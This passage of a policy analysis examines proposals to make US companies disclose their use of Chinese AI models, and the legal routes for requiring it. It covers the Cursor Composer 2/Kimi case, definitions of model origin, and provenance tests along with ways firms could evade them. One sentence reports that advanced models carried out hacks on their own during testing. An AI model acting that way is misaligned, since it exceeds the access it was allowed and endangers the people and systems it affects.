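Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in the most sensitive parts of government. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using it for defence work without a waiver. The act also has provisions on AI from other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A companion measure dealt with DeepSeek on national security systems, and the later DHS order covered what these measures had left out.

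The chairmen had wanted more, and in December 2025 they and other Republicans urged the department to add DeepSeek and 16 other firms to its list of Chinese military companies, which would limit the department's ability to contract with them. Congress normally passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. The act for fiscal 2027 is therefore an obvious place to extend the DeepSeek provisions to other developers.

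The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has taken a broader approach. In March 2026 it published a draft clause that would have required contractors to use American AI systems and to disclose the AI they used in their work for the government. GSA made some changes in response to contractors' comments. It then issued the policy for new contracts as a "deviation", which let contracting officers use it immediately, before any formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The law firm Wiley announced the final wording in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Because GSA revised the draft, summaries from the spring may be wrong about what contractors may use or must disclose.

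GSA's approach shows how the administration could obtain some disclosure quickly. A business that wants to sell to the government has to accept its terms, so GSA did not need to finish a rule binding every company. But GSA has no such leverage over a business that sells only to the public, so officials would need some other authority to make Airbnb, for example, post a notice about its use of Qwen.

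### The government website that used an Alibaba model

In September 2026, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model for searches of proposed regulations. Two months earlier, DHS had told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The site did not violate that order because Alibaba is a different company, which shows that banning one developer does little to keep Chinese models out of federal systems.

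The risk to data was probably modest, since proposed regulations are public. Visitors' searches could still reveal what a company or campaign group was worried about, if anyone outside the agency could see them. Accuracy matters more for this kind of tool, because a citizen who searches for rules on imports from China needs to see all the relevant ones and may never notice an omission.

It is unclear whether the responsible officials knew which model the site used. Either they knew and saw no conflict with the administration's warnings about Chinese AI, or they lacked the basic knowledge that the disclosure plan would require of private companies.

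Agencies already publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. An entry might record that a website has an AI search function and name the contractor that built it, but unless it also names the underlying model, readers cannot use it to answer the question that Reuters' report raised. Adding the model's name, version and original developer to each entry would be the easiest first step. It would also let the government test whether suppliers can provide this information before requiring it of everyone else.

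### Bills and state rules

Moolenaar and the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. The bill would mean the government no longer had to ban developers one at a time. Instead, the government would keep a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it, except for purposes such as research and testing. The Alibaba model on the regulations website would be an obvious candidate for the list. Congress had still not passed the bill on 19 October, when Moolenaar welcomed the DeepSeek order and said his bill would ban "all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems", as quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

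Another bill, whose progress The Star reported on 6 September, comes closer to the aim of the disclosure plan. It would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The government would issue the warnings, so businesses would not have to announce anything about their own software. Officials could also explain which model worried them and why.

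Both bills will expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could reintroduce them but would then need Democratic votes in the House. Only the two Republican chairmen signed the House report, and Democrats on their committees do not appear to have issued a joint response. The No Adversarial AI Act has Democratic sponsors in both chambers, which suggests that limits on the government's own use could survive the change of majority.

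Democrats' approach to private companies is harder to predict. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that they planned to investigate AI firms and push for new rules after advanced models carried out hacks on their own during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Democrats are concerned with how models behave, so they may prefer safety rules for all developers to a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

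State restrictions mostly cover state-owned devices. Texas banned DeepSeek from its devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Like the federal order, these bans do not apply to private companies.

California has come closer to requiring a public notice. Since January 2026, state law has required developers whose generative AI is available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, which could include an American firm that retrains Qwen for a public product. It does not require companies to state the country of origin, and it does not cover those that use a model unchanged. But it shows that a legislature can require AI companies to publish information without banning anything.

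| Measure | Who is bound | Chinese models covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act of December 2025 | The Defense Department and its contractors | DeepSeek and High-Flyer by name, with provisions on other developers | In force |
| DHS order of July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and their contractors through a standard clause | DeepSeek and products built on it | In force |
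| GSA contract clause | Firms with new GSA contracts that include it | Depends on the clause's final terms | In use before formal rulemaking |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Any that the government lists | Not known to have passed; would expire on 3 January |
| Open-source bill of September 2026 | The federal government | Chinese open models in general | Not known to have passed; would expire on 3 January |
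| House chairmen's restrictions | Agencies, contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | All Chinese open-weight models | Recommended only |
| Disclosure plan | US companies, not yet defined | Not yet defined | Under discussion when last reported |

### Public support for American open models

Bans and notices both work better if companies have an alternative to Chinese models. The chairmen hope to provide one through federal computing time and government purchases.

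The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models and promised to improve researchers' access to computing. A month later, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to AI2, the research institute that makes OLMo. That is large for a research grant but small for the AI industry. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent $40 million, more than a quarter of that, just to adapt Qwen.

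Free computing would help most with training, a startup's largest obstacle. It would do little for an established company such as Amazon, which has plenty of its own chips. Now that Amazon has released Ergo, the better reason for public support is to ensure that other American models follow.

In return for computing time, the government could require a developer to publish weights under a permissive licence, name any models it trained on, and keep releasing security fixes for several years. A company choosing between Ergo and Kimi would then know more about where the American model came from and how long it would receive fixes.

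Government purchases would provide a steadier income than a grant. But if agencies had to buy American models regardless of quality, developers would have less reason to match Kimi on price or performance. Private companies would know this, so a federal contract would do little to persuade them to switch. The chairmen's plan would work better if agencies tested the American models on ordinary government tasks and published the results, including the cost of each finished task. DoorDash and Airbnb could then use the results to decide whether to switch.

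## How could a rule define a Chinese model and detect an undisclosed one?

In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, the programming model in its Cursor tool, and presented it as its own work. It did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. An outside developer found out within hours, largely because Cursor's network traffic contained the name of the base model. A disclosure rule would also have to catch companies that don't leak the name.

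### How a developer found Kimi inside Composer 2

The developer, who posts on X as Fynn, read Cursor's internet traffic using a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, one of Cursor's outgoing requests named a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

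Fynn joked that Cursor could at least have renamed the model. If it had, or if the block had been working, the request would have revealed nothing. Moonshot's staff checked a different way, by testing Composer 2's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*.

Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. Cursor then trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi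 base.

Moonshot's licence might have required Cursor to credit Kimi from the start. A forum thread, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes the relevant clause, which requires a product with revenue above $20 million a month to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. The clause has the same thresholds as the one for Kimi K2 and also covers products built on derivatives. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the revenue threshold.

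However, Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the inference provider Fireworks. The partnership's terms are not public and may have replaced the credit requirement. BestHub reports that Moonshot employees had publicly asked Cursor whether it was complying with the licence and paying, so they apparently didn't know about the partnership.

A licence is therefore a poor substitute for a disclosure rule. Only Moonshot could have enforced the clause, and after the story came out, the company said it was proud that Cursor had built on Kimi. Cursor's customers had no right to the information.

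### Whose model is it?

A rule could define a Chinese model by where its developer is headquartered, who owns the developer, or where the model was trained. Headquarters are the easiest to check, because company registers and the developer's own publications normally show them, but a company can move its headquarters to another country, such as Singapore. A rule could limit this problem by using the location of the headquarters when the model was released, so that a later move would not change the model's status.

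An ownership test would catch some companies that move out of China, but it requires shareholder lists that private startups rarely publish. The 2024 law that ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok combines location and ownership tests. It covers companies based in a foreign adversary country, and companies elsewhere if people or firms based in such a country own at least 20 percent. If the same rule applied to AI, a California startup's model could count as Chinese because Tencent owned 20 percent of the company, a result that officials might want but the startup's customers would not expect.

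The place of training is the worst basis for defining a Chinese model. If Moonshot trained its next model on rented chips in Malaysia, the model would count as Malaysian, even though the same people would have made the same decisions about its data and behaviour. An inspector also could not check where a model was trained, because its weights do not record the location.

### When does a descendant stop being Chinese?

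Most of the companies in this story have modified the model they use. Airbnb and Thomson Reuters customised Qwen, so a rule limited to the exact weights Alibaba published would probably not cover them.

A rule could exempt a model after enough retraining, for example once the new owner had supplied more than half of the total computing used to train it. Composer 2 would easily qualify by Robinson's figures. But the inspector would have to rely on the company's own records, and a company near the limit could run extra training to cross it. Computing is also a poor measure of what survives from the base model, since long training on code might leave the model's answers about Taiwan unchanged.

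A simpler test is whether the company started from weights that a Chinese developer had released. If it did, the model counts as Chinese, however much training followed. That may seem unfair to Thomson Reuters after all its retraining, but the company could explain that work in its notice. The test also covers compressed copies and the version of Meta's Llama 3 that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, because DeepSeek released those weights. Meta's original Llama would stay exempt.

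Regulators would also have to decide how to treat merged models. A developer can average the weights of several models that share a base, and one of those models may contribute only a small part of the result. A rule could ignore contributions below, say, 5 percent.

Distilled models are harder to classify. Some of Nvidia's Nemotron models were trained on R1's answers but started from other weights. If that makes them partly Chinese, Kimi K3 would also count as partly American if US agencies are right that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of American models. A rule that covered distillation would also apply to companies that bought one set of training examples generated by a Chinese model but never ran such a model themselves.

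Leaving distillation out creates a loophole. Anysphere could train a new model on Composer 2's answers, starting from American weights, and stop posting the notice. But it would have to repeat much of the work that made Kimi attractive as a base, so few companies would do this just to avoid the notice.

### What counts as use?

Airbnb's assistant writes to customers, which counts as use under any definition. Whether its daily summaries of support cases count is less clear, because only employees may read them, but they describe customers and can affect how the company treats them. A rule that applied to any model that answers customers or handles their records would cover both, but not a model that only helps programmers write tests.

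Testing a model should probably not count as using it, because a company that tries Qwen and rejects it has nothing useful to tell its customers. Cursor used a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family to study how extra training on code affects later reinforcement learning. If experiments counted, Cursor would have to name Alibaba as well as Moonshot, though no customer used the Qwen model.

A supplier's product counts only if the buyer can find out which model it uses. It would be unreasonable to penalise a bank for not disclosing the model underlying Composer 2 in the hours before Anysphere disclosed it. The seller would therefore have to tell the buyer first which model the product uses.

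Thresholds would exempt small businesses, but they should not depend on what a company spends on the model, since heavy use of an open-weight model can cost very little. Annual revenue is a better company-wide threshold, because accountants already calculate it and it does not fall when a model gets cheaper. A threshold based on the number of customers affected would fit the rule's purpose more closely, but companies would have to start tracking that number.

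### Three definitions applied

The definitions below combine these choices. They are illustrations, since the administration has not published a definition.

- **Narrow:** a company must post a notice if it offers customers a model exactly as a China-based developer released it.
- **Middle:** a company with more than $100 million in annual revenue must post a notice if a model answers its customers or handles their records, and the model's weights descend from weights that a China-based developer released. Sellers of any size must also tell their business customers about such models.
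- **Broad:** any company must post a notice if it uses, tests, sells or buys a product containing a Chinese model, a descendant of one, or a model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

| Company | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | No, if customising Qwen changed its weights | Yes, for the assistant and the summaries | Yes |
| DoorDash | No, for the internal tasks it has described | Only if a Chinese model answers customers or handles their records | Yes, even for models it only evaluated |
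| Anysphere (Cursor) | No, because it retrained Kimi | Yes, and it must tell business customers | Yes, for Kimi and for the Qwen experiment |
| Thomson Reuters | No, because it retrained Qwen | Yes, if the model handles customers' documents and the rule reaches a Canadian group | Yes, if the rule reaches a Canadian group |
| A cloud host such as Amazon | Yes, unless it serves an altered copy | It must tell its buyers, but hosting alone requires no public notice | Yes |

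The narrow definition would require a notice from Amazon but probably not from Airbnb. A company could also avoid the requirement by fine-tuning the model for a few minutes.

The broad definition would cover every business whose programmers use Composer 2, and perhaps customers of Nvidia's Nemotron. So many companies would post notices that readers could not tell Airbnb's assistant from a brief, abandoned test. The middle definition covers the cases Washington has complained about, except for some of DoorDash's internal uses.

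### What would an AI bill of materials contain?

The middle definition depends on sellers telling buyers what is in their products. The House chairmen's proposed AI bill of materials would give sellers a standard way to do this. Two suitable formats already exist: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both were created to list the components of ordinary software and later added fields for AI models and datasets.

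Software can read either format, so a bank could search the entries for thousands of products and find every one that contains Qwen. CycloneDX has a field for a component's ancestors, and SPDX links one model's entry to another's. Neither format requires the original developer's country, so a disclosure rule would have to add that requirement.

An entry for an invented travel company's fine-tuned Qwen might contain the following, here in plain words instead of code:

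| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Support Assistant 3.2, a language model |
| Supplier | Example Travel Software, United States |
| Parent model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Parent's developer | Alibaba, China |
| Changes to the weights | Fine-tuned on 200,000 past support conversations, then compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Parent's licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Training data | Company records; Alibaba has not published the data for the parent model |
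| Hash of the weights file | 9f2c…e41b |
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about bookings |

The hash is a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone changes a single weight, the code changes, so a buyer can check that the file it received is the one in the entry. But the hash doesn't show the file's history. If the supplier leaves out the line about Qwen, the buyer won't know that the model came from Alibaba, even if every other line is correct.

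Voluntary records often omit a model's parent. On Hugging Face, developers can name the parent in an optional field that nobody verifies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 percent of the site's models documented no parent. Some of these developers presumably trained a model from scratch, but others just left the field empty. A rule should therefore require the seller either to name the parent or to state that the model started from random weights. A seller who hid the parent would then be making a false statement that someone could check.

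### Comparing the weights

The best check is to compare the suspect model's weights with those of the models it may be derived from. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small components called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers. Unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy of Llama still resembles unit 500 in the original, but it would resemble unit 500 in a separately trained model only by chance.

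Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test calculates how likely such a close match would be if the two models had started from separate random weights. They tried it on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training.

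That is a good result for continued training, but Composer 2 is a more extreme case. If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model. Much of that may have been used to let the model attempt tasks, which takes a lot of computing but doesn't necessarily change the weights very much. The test might well still detect Kimi, but the Llemma result doesn't prove that it would.

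To hide the parent model, a company could shuffle its own model's hidden units, which leaves the answers unchanged and defeats the basic test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the units by how they behave. It gave clear signals for every related pair of models they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and no unusual pattern of false signals across 141 unrelated pairs.

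Bin Adil and Aamir wrote a tool that can make such a comparison in about two minutes on a laptop, by reading a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parentage. It identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and made no false match in 107 comparisons with other bases. However, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to nearly 3 percent. The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merged one, and in one test its estimates were within about 1 percentage point of the published figures. A 5 percent threshold for merges might therefore be enforceable, at least when the inspector knows which models to look for.

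Comparing models' internal activity is less reliable than comparing their weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 questions to seven models, none derived from another, and compared their internal activity. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier test treated only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models were unrelated, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to training, since models that learn from similar text may develop similar internal patterns. Their method, which compares how the activity changes from layer to layer, was better at separating related models from unrelated ones.

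Even a strong match in the weights may not settle a dispute. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927 in how the weights vary across layers. Unrelated pairs usually score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the online repository with the analysis later disappeared, and that no neutral party could rerun it. An American rule would need an official laboratory to rerun such comparisons, like the one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that already tests Chinese models.

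All these methods test whether a model comes from a particular parent model, rather than whether it is Chinese. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models in *Who Built This Model?* They found that earlier weight tests recognised two models with a shared base, but often could not tell models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated ones. If Alibaba privately supplied a customer with an unpublished size of Qwen, those tests could miss it. The paper's own measure, based on how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer, was much better at recognising models from the same series.

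### Testing from the outside

An inspector who has only the finished product can start with the tokenizer. Each developer's tokenizer divides text into tokens in its own way, and companies that retrain a model normally keep the original tokenizer because the weights have learned to work with its tokens. Many services report how many tokens they charged for, so the inspector can send unusual strings of text and compare the reported counts with those from Kimi's public tokenizer. A match is a good reason to investigate but not proof, since anyone may use a published tokenizer for a model trained from scratch.

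The inspector can also compare the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models up to 3,000 random fragments of text and recorded the next token each one chose. A derived model should agree with its parent more often than with any of a set of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct.

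Using more fragments helped the test find more derived models, but it also began to pick up weak similarities between models with no common parent. The test also needed a good comparison set. When the researchers compared against only four unrelated models in their more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the reported matches were correct. An inspector checking a legal assistant would therefore need other legal models to compare it with.

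*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Good models tend to agree on right answers, so the test uses 40 questions on which the suspected parent consistently chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. A descendant tends to inherit these mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a Qwen3 model not derived from Qwen 2.5 did so on 10.

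Across 56 public models and 770 pairs, the test found 87.8 percent of related pairs when the researchers set it to flag 1 percent of unrelated ones. The method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4 percent under the same conditions. Most of that gap comes from differences in how questions are formatted for each model, and the older methods did far better when the researchers used one format for all models. But an inspector usually can't choose the format inside a finished product, so testing with mixed formats is more realistic. When Zhang and colleagues also varied the instructions and settings around the models, the detection rate was 93.5 percent.

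Neither study tested a model nearly as big as Composer 2. The largest in *Stemma* had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Both studies also assume the company is not trying to evade the test. A company that knew the questions came from a public collection could train its model to answer them differently.

Similar training data can also cause false alarms. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 models gave the highest probability in response to 250 factual prompts. Fine-tuned models with a shared base had an average similarity of 0.39, while models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. A test like this could therefore mistake an American model trained on much of the same text as Qwen for a Qwen derivative.

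### Distillation leaves fewer traces

A comparison of weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent. Tests of a model's output sometimes work. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) examined seven models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and correctly picked R1 from ten candidate teachers each time. But the method relied on R1's written reasoning, and it never identified the teacher when the researchers used only R1's final answers.

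*Watermark Basins* (2026) reports much better results when the teacher's developer has watermarked its output by slightly steering the choice of words to form a hidden statistical pattern. The test found 96 to 100 percent of the distilled models at a threshold that should wrongly flag 5 percent of others. This could help Anthropic find out who has copied Claude, but it would help an American inspector much less, because DeepSeek has no obvious reason to watermark its answers to help US inspectors.

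### How many innocent products would a screening flag?

Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 products whose sellers all say they contain no Chinese model, and 100 of those sellers are wrong or lying. The inspector uses the output test in *Stemma*, which has an 87.8 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate.

If all the hidden models descend from Kimi K2.5 and the inspector tests only for that model, the screening finds about 88 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900 products. About one flag in eleven is false, which is tolerable for a first check.

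But the inspector will not usually know which of the many Chinese base models to look for, and the 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each comparison. If the inspector compares every product with 20 models, and the errors are independent, about 18 percent of innocent products (1 − 0.99^20), or 164 products, will get at least one false flag.

| | Tested against one parent | Tested against 20 possible parents |
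|---|---|---|
| Hidden Chinese models found | 88 of 100 | At least 88 of 100 |
| Innocent products flagged | 9 of 900 | About 164 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are false | About 9% | About 65% |

The number of wrongly flagged products is probably between 9 and 164, because similar Chinese models would tend to trigger false flags on the same products. But fewer than one in ten products may contain a hidden Chinese model. If only 20 of the 1,000 did, the inspector would find about 18 of them and could wrongly flag as many as 178 others.

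A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but nobody knows how much it would also reduce detection. The study's 1 percent rate comes from six or seven mistakes among 672 unrelated pairs, which are too few pairs to measure a rate of one in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as the sole basis for enforcement.

The inspector should therefore use the output test only to decide which sellers must show their weights. Even if the weight comparison were wrong 3 percent of the time, it would clear all but about five of the 164 wrongly flagged products.

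### Which definition could an inspector enforce?

The middle definition is the easiest of the three to enforce, if the rule lets the inspector see the weights. Chinese developers publish theirs, so the inspector already has one of the two sets to compare. Sellers would resist handing over a model they had spent millions on, but a fingerprint of it might be enough. The one that Bin Adil and Aamir calculate is about 1.5 megabytes, and the seller could produce it on its own machines while the inspector watched.

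The inspector would also have to confirm that the product runs on these weights, since a seller could present an American model and keep serving customers with Qwen. One check is to ask the model on the seller's machine and the product the same questions, with the same settings, and see whether the answers agree.

The narrow definition is even easier to check, because a matching hash proves that a file is an exact copy, but it is just as easy to avoid. To enforce much of the broad definition, an inspector would need training records, cloud bills and employees willing to talk. Testing a finished product cannot show that an engineer tried Kimi last spring or that the accounts department uses a model to sort invoices, and tests for distillation work only in favourable conditions. The middle definition has some of the same weakness, because it covers internal summaries of customers' cases. If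 Airbnb had never told anyone about its summaries, a guest testing the chatbot could not have discovered them.

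## Could the government lawfully compel the disclosure?

The administration would need a law that lets an agency require the disclosure, and the requirement would have to respect companies' freedom of speech. Unless Congress passes a new statute, finding such a law is probably the harder part. Even with a new statute, the First Amendment would limit what the government could make companies say.

By early December, no lawyer appears to have published an analysis of the November plan, probably because there is no text to analyse. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* names no legal basis. The best guides are existing statutes and court rulings on other kinds of disclosure.

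The White House science office advises and coordinates, so it cannot issue such a rule. An executive order from Trump would bind federal agencies, but it could impose a duty on a company such as Airbnb only if the Constitution or a statute gave him that power.

### Treasury's emergency powers

The Treasury's most useful law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president may "regulate, direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. *Presidential authorities*, a section of the U.S. Code, includes "use" among those dealings. The government could argue that Alibaba's copyright gives it a continuing interest in Qwen, and that the Treasury may therefore regulate how Airbnb uses the model.

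This argument is stronger for some models than for others. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 gives it continuing rights against large hosts, and Amazon reportedly pays it a share of revenue. Under a permissive licence, the developer keeps little more than its copyright, and courts have not settled whether weights can be copyrighted. The Treasury's sanctions regulations usually define an interest very broadly, including indirect interests, which helps the government.

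The bigger problem is that IEEPA doesn't mention public notices. It lets the president make people keep records and "furnish under oath, in the form of reports or otherwise, complete information" about the dealings it covers. That describes reports to the government, since companies don't post website notices under oath.

This omission matters more since *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the act's long list of powers does not include tariffs, and that no earlier president had read it to confer that power. A company could make much the same argument against compulsory public notices.

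However, the ruling offers less support for a challenge to a notice than for a challenge to a tariff. The majority relied heavily on the difference between regulating and raising revenue, and a notice raises no revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court also declined to define the outer limits of the president's power to regulate imports. Only three justices invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance. A sentence on a website is a much smaller measure than the tariffs, which the government itself valued in trillions of dollars.

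The Treasury could try to get around the omission by banning the use of Chinese models and then licensing every company that posts a notice. IEEPA lets the president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so the notice would become a condition of the license. This is the neatest route in theory, but it requires the ban that officials were trying to avoid, and it works only if the Treasury has the power to impose that ban.

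### Are model weights "informational materials"?

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, according to the opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (reproduced on FindLaw). In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover newer media such as CD-ROMs, "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

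Two judges used the exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. In October a judge in Pennsylvania held that a rule can regulate informational materials through its effects, even if it never mentions them, and these restrictions would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing videos. In December Judge Carl Nichols in Washington reached the same result by looking at the government's purpose. ASIL Insights (2021) explains that officials wanted to keep data from flowing to China and propaganda from entering the United States, and that both counted as informational materials.

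Congress later passed a law to force the sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The exemption therefore limits the president's emergency powers but not what Congress can do by statute.

Qwen's weights look like information because they are a published file that anyone can download and study, but people use weights to run software and do not read them. The Justice Department has favoured a narrow reading. Its rule on sending Americans' sensitive data abroad contains the same exemption, in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, but a companion definition limits the term to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. Weights would probably fall outside that definition, but it would not settle the question because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*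 (Vagle, 2026) finds it similarly unclear whether weights are speech.

Even if weights are informational materials, a notice would interfere with them much less than the TikTok restrictions did with videos. Airbnb could still download the next version of Qwen and would only have to post one sentence about it. The Pennsylvania judge accepted that a rule may burden such materials slightly without regulating them. But the aim Reuters described would weaken the government's argument, because the burden is hard to call slight if officials designed the rule to make companies give up Chinese weights.

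### The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, which it used against Kaspersky, are probably the existing power best suited to requiring disclosure. The department can ban a foreign adversary's technology, which can include AI, or allow its use on conditions that reduce the risk. Those conditions could include a notice to customers.

The department's rule on internet-connected cars, issued in January 2025, is a partial precedent. It restricts Chinese and Russian technology in those cars and makes manufacturers declare that they comply. But manufacturers send the declarations to the department, and buyers never see them.

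The supply-chain rules rest on a national emergency that Trump declared under IEEPA in 2019, so the exemption for informational materials applies to them too. The department can also act only if it finds that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, and a notice is an odd remedy for such a risk. If Airbnb's use of Qwen endangers national security, a notice on its website does not remove the danger. Officials could reply that a notice lets customers protect themselves. That is convincing for a bank that can restrict what Cursor does on its computers, but much less so for someone asking Airbnb for a refund.

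The department's better-known power over exports doesn't cover domestic use. The June order to Anthropic that Khawam describes concerned foreigners' access to American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that the department lacked clear legal authority even to control transfers of AI systems.

### Investors, consumers and contractors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require listed companies to publish information that is "necessary or appropriate for the proper protection of investors". Listed companies must already disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Airbnb might have to disclose its use of Qwen if sanctions on Alibaba could seriously disrupt its customer support. But Airbnb says its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models, and DoorDash thinks it could replace most of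 its Chinese models almost immediately, so neither company's use is obviously material. Any such disclosure would also appear in an annual report, which few of their customers read.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Silence alone rarely deceives anyone, as the commission accepted in a 1984 decision about tractors. Most Airbnb guests, for example, probably have no belief about which model answers them. Anysphere would have been a better target in March, when it presented Composer 2 as its own work. The FTC's rule on "Made in USA" labels similarly punishes sellers who falsely claim American origin but doesn't require other sellers to state where their products came from.

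Contract terms are the easiest to impose, because a business can refuse them by not selling to the government. But the president's procurement powers must serve economy and efficiency, and several appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use them to require vaccination for contractors' employees. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. An agency could therefore make Thomson Reuters name the models behind the research services it buys, but would have more trouble requiring a notice about products the company sells to private law firms.

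| Route | Procedure | Companies it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's emergency powers | An emergency declaration and a report to Congress; regulations can then take effect without public comment | Anyone under US jurisdiction who uses a covered model |
| Commerce's supply-chain rules | A decision on one transaction, or a general rule; the one on cars took about ten months | The same, if the department finds enough risk |
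| Securities disclosure | A proposal, public comments and an economic analysis | Listed companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash |
| The FTC's power over deception | A complaint against one company, or a general rule that can take years | Companies that mislead consumers |
| Contract terms | New or amended contracts | Companies that sell to the government |
| A new statute | Votes in both chambers and the president's signature, then usually an agency rule | Whichever companies Congress chooses |

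### A new statute

Congress could settle the question of authority with a paragraph of legislation, as it did for the two closest precedents. The D.C. Circuit explained in *American Meat Institute v. AGRI* (2014) that Congress required country-of-origin labels on meat and told the agriculture secretary to implement them. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to write a disclosure rule on minerals from the war zone in eastern Congo.

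Current bills have other aims. One from Representative Bill Huizenga targets Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The bipartisan AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the FTC set disclosure rules for training data. A sponsor could add a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but Congress would have to pass it, and control of Congress changes in January.

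### How courts test compelled speech

When the government makes a company publish something about its products, it regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it, and it usually loses.
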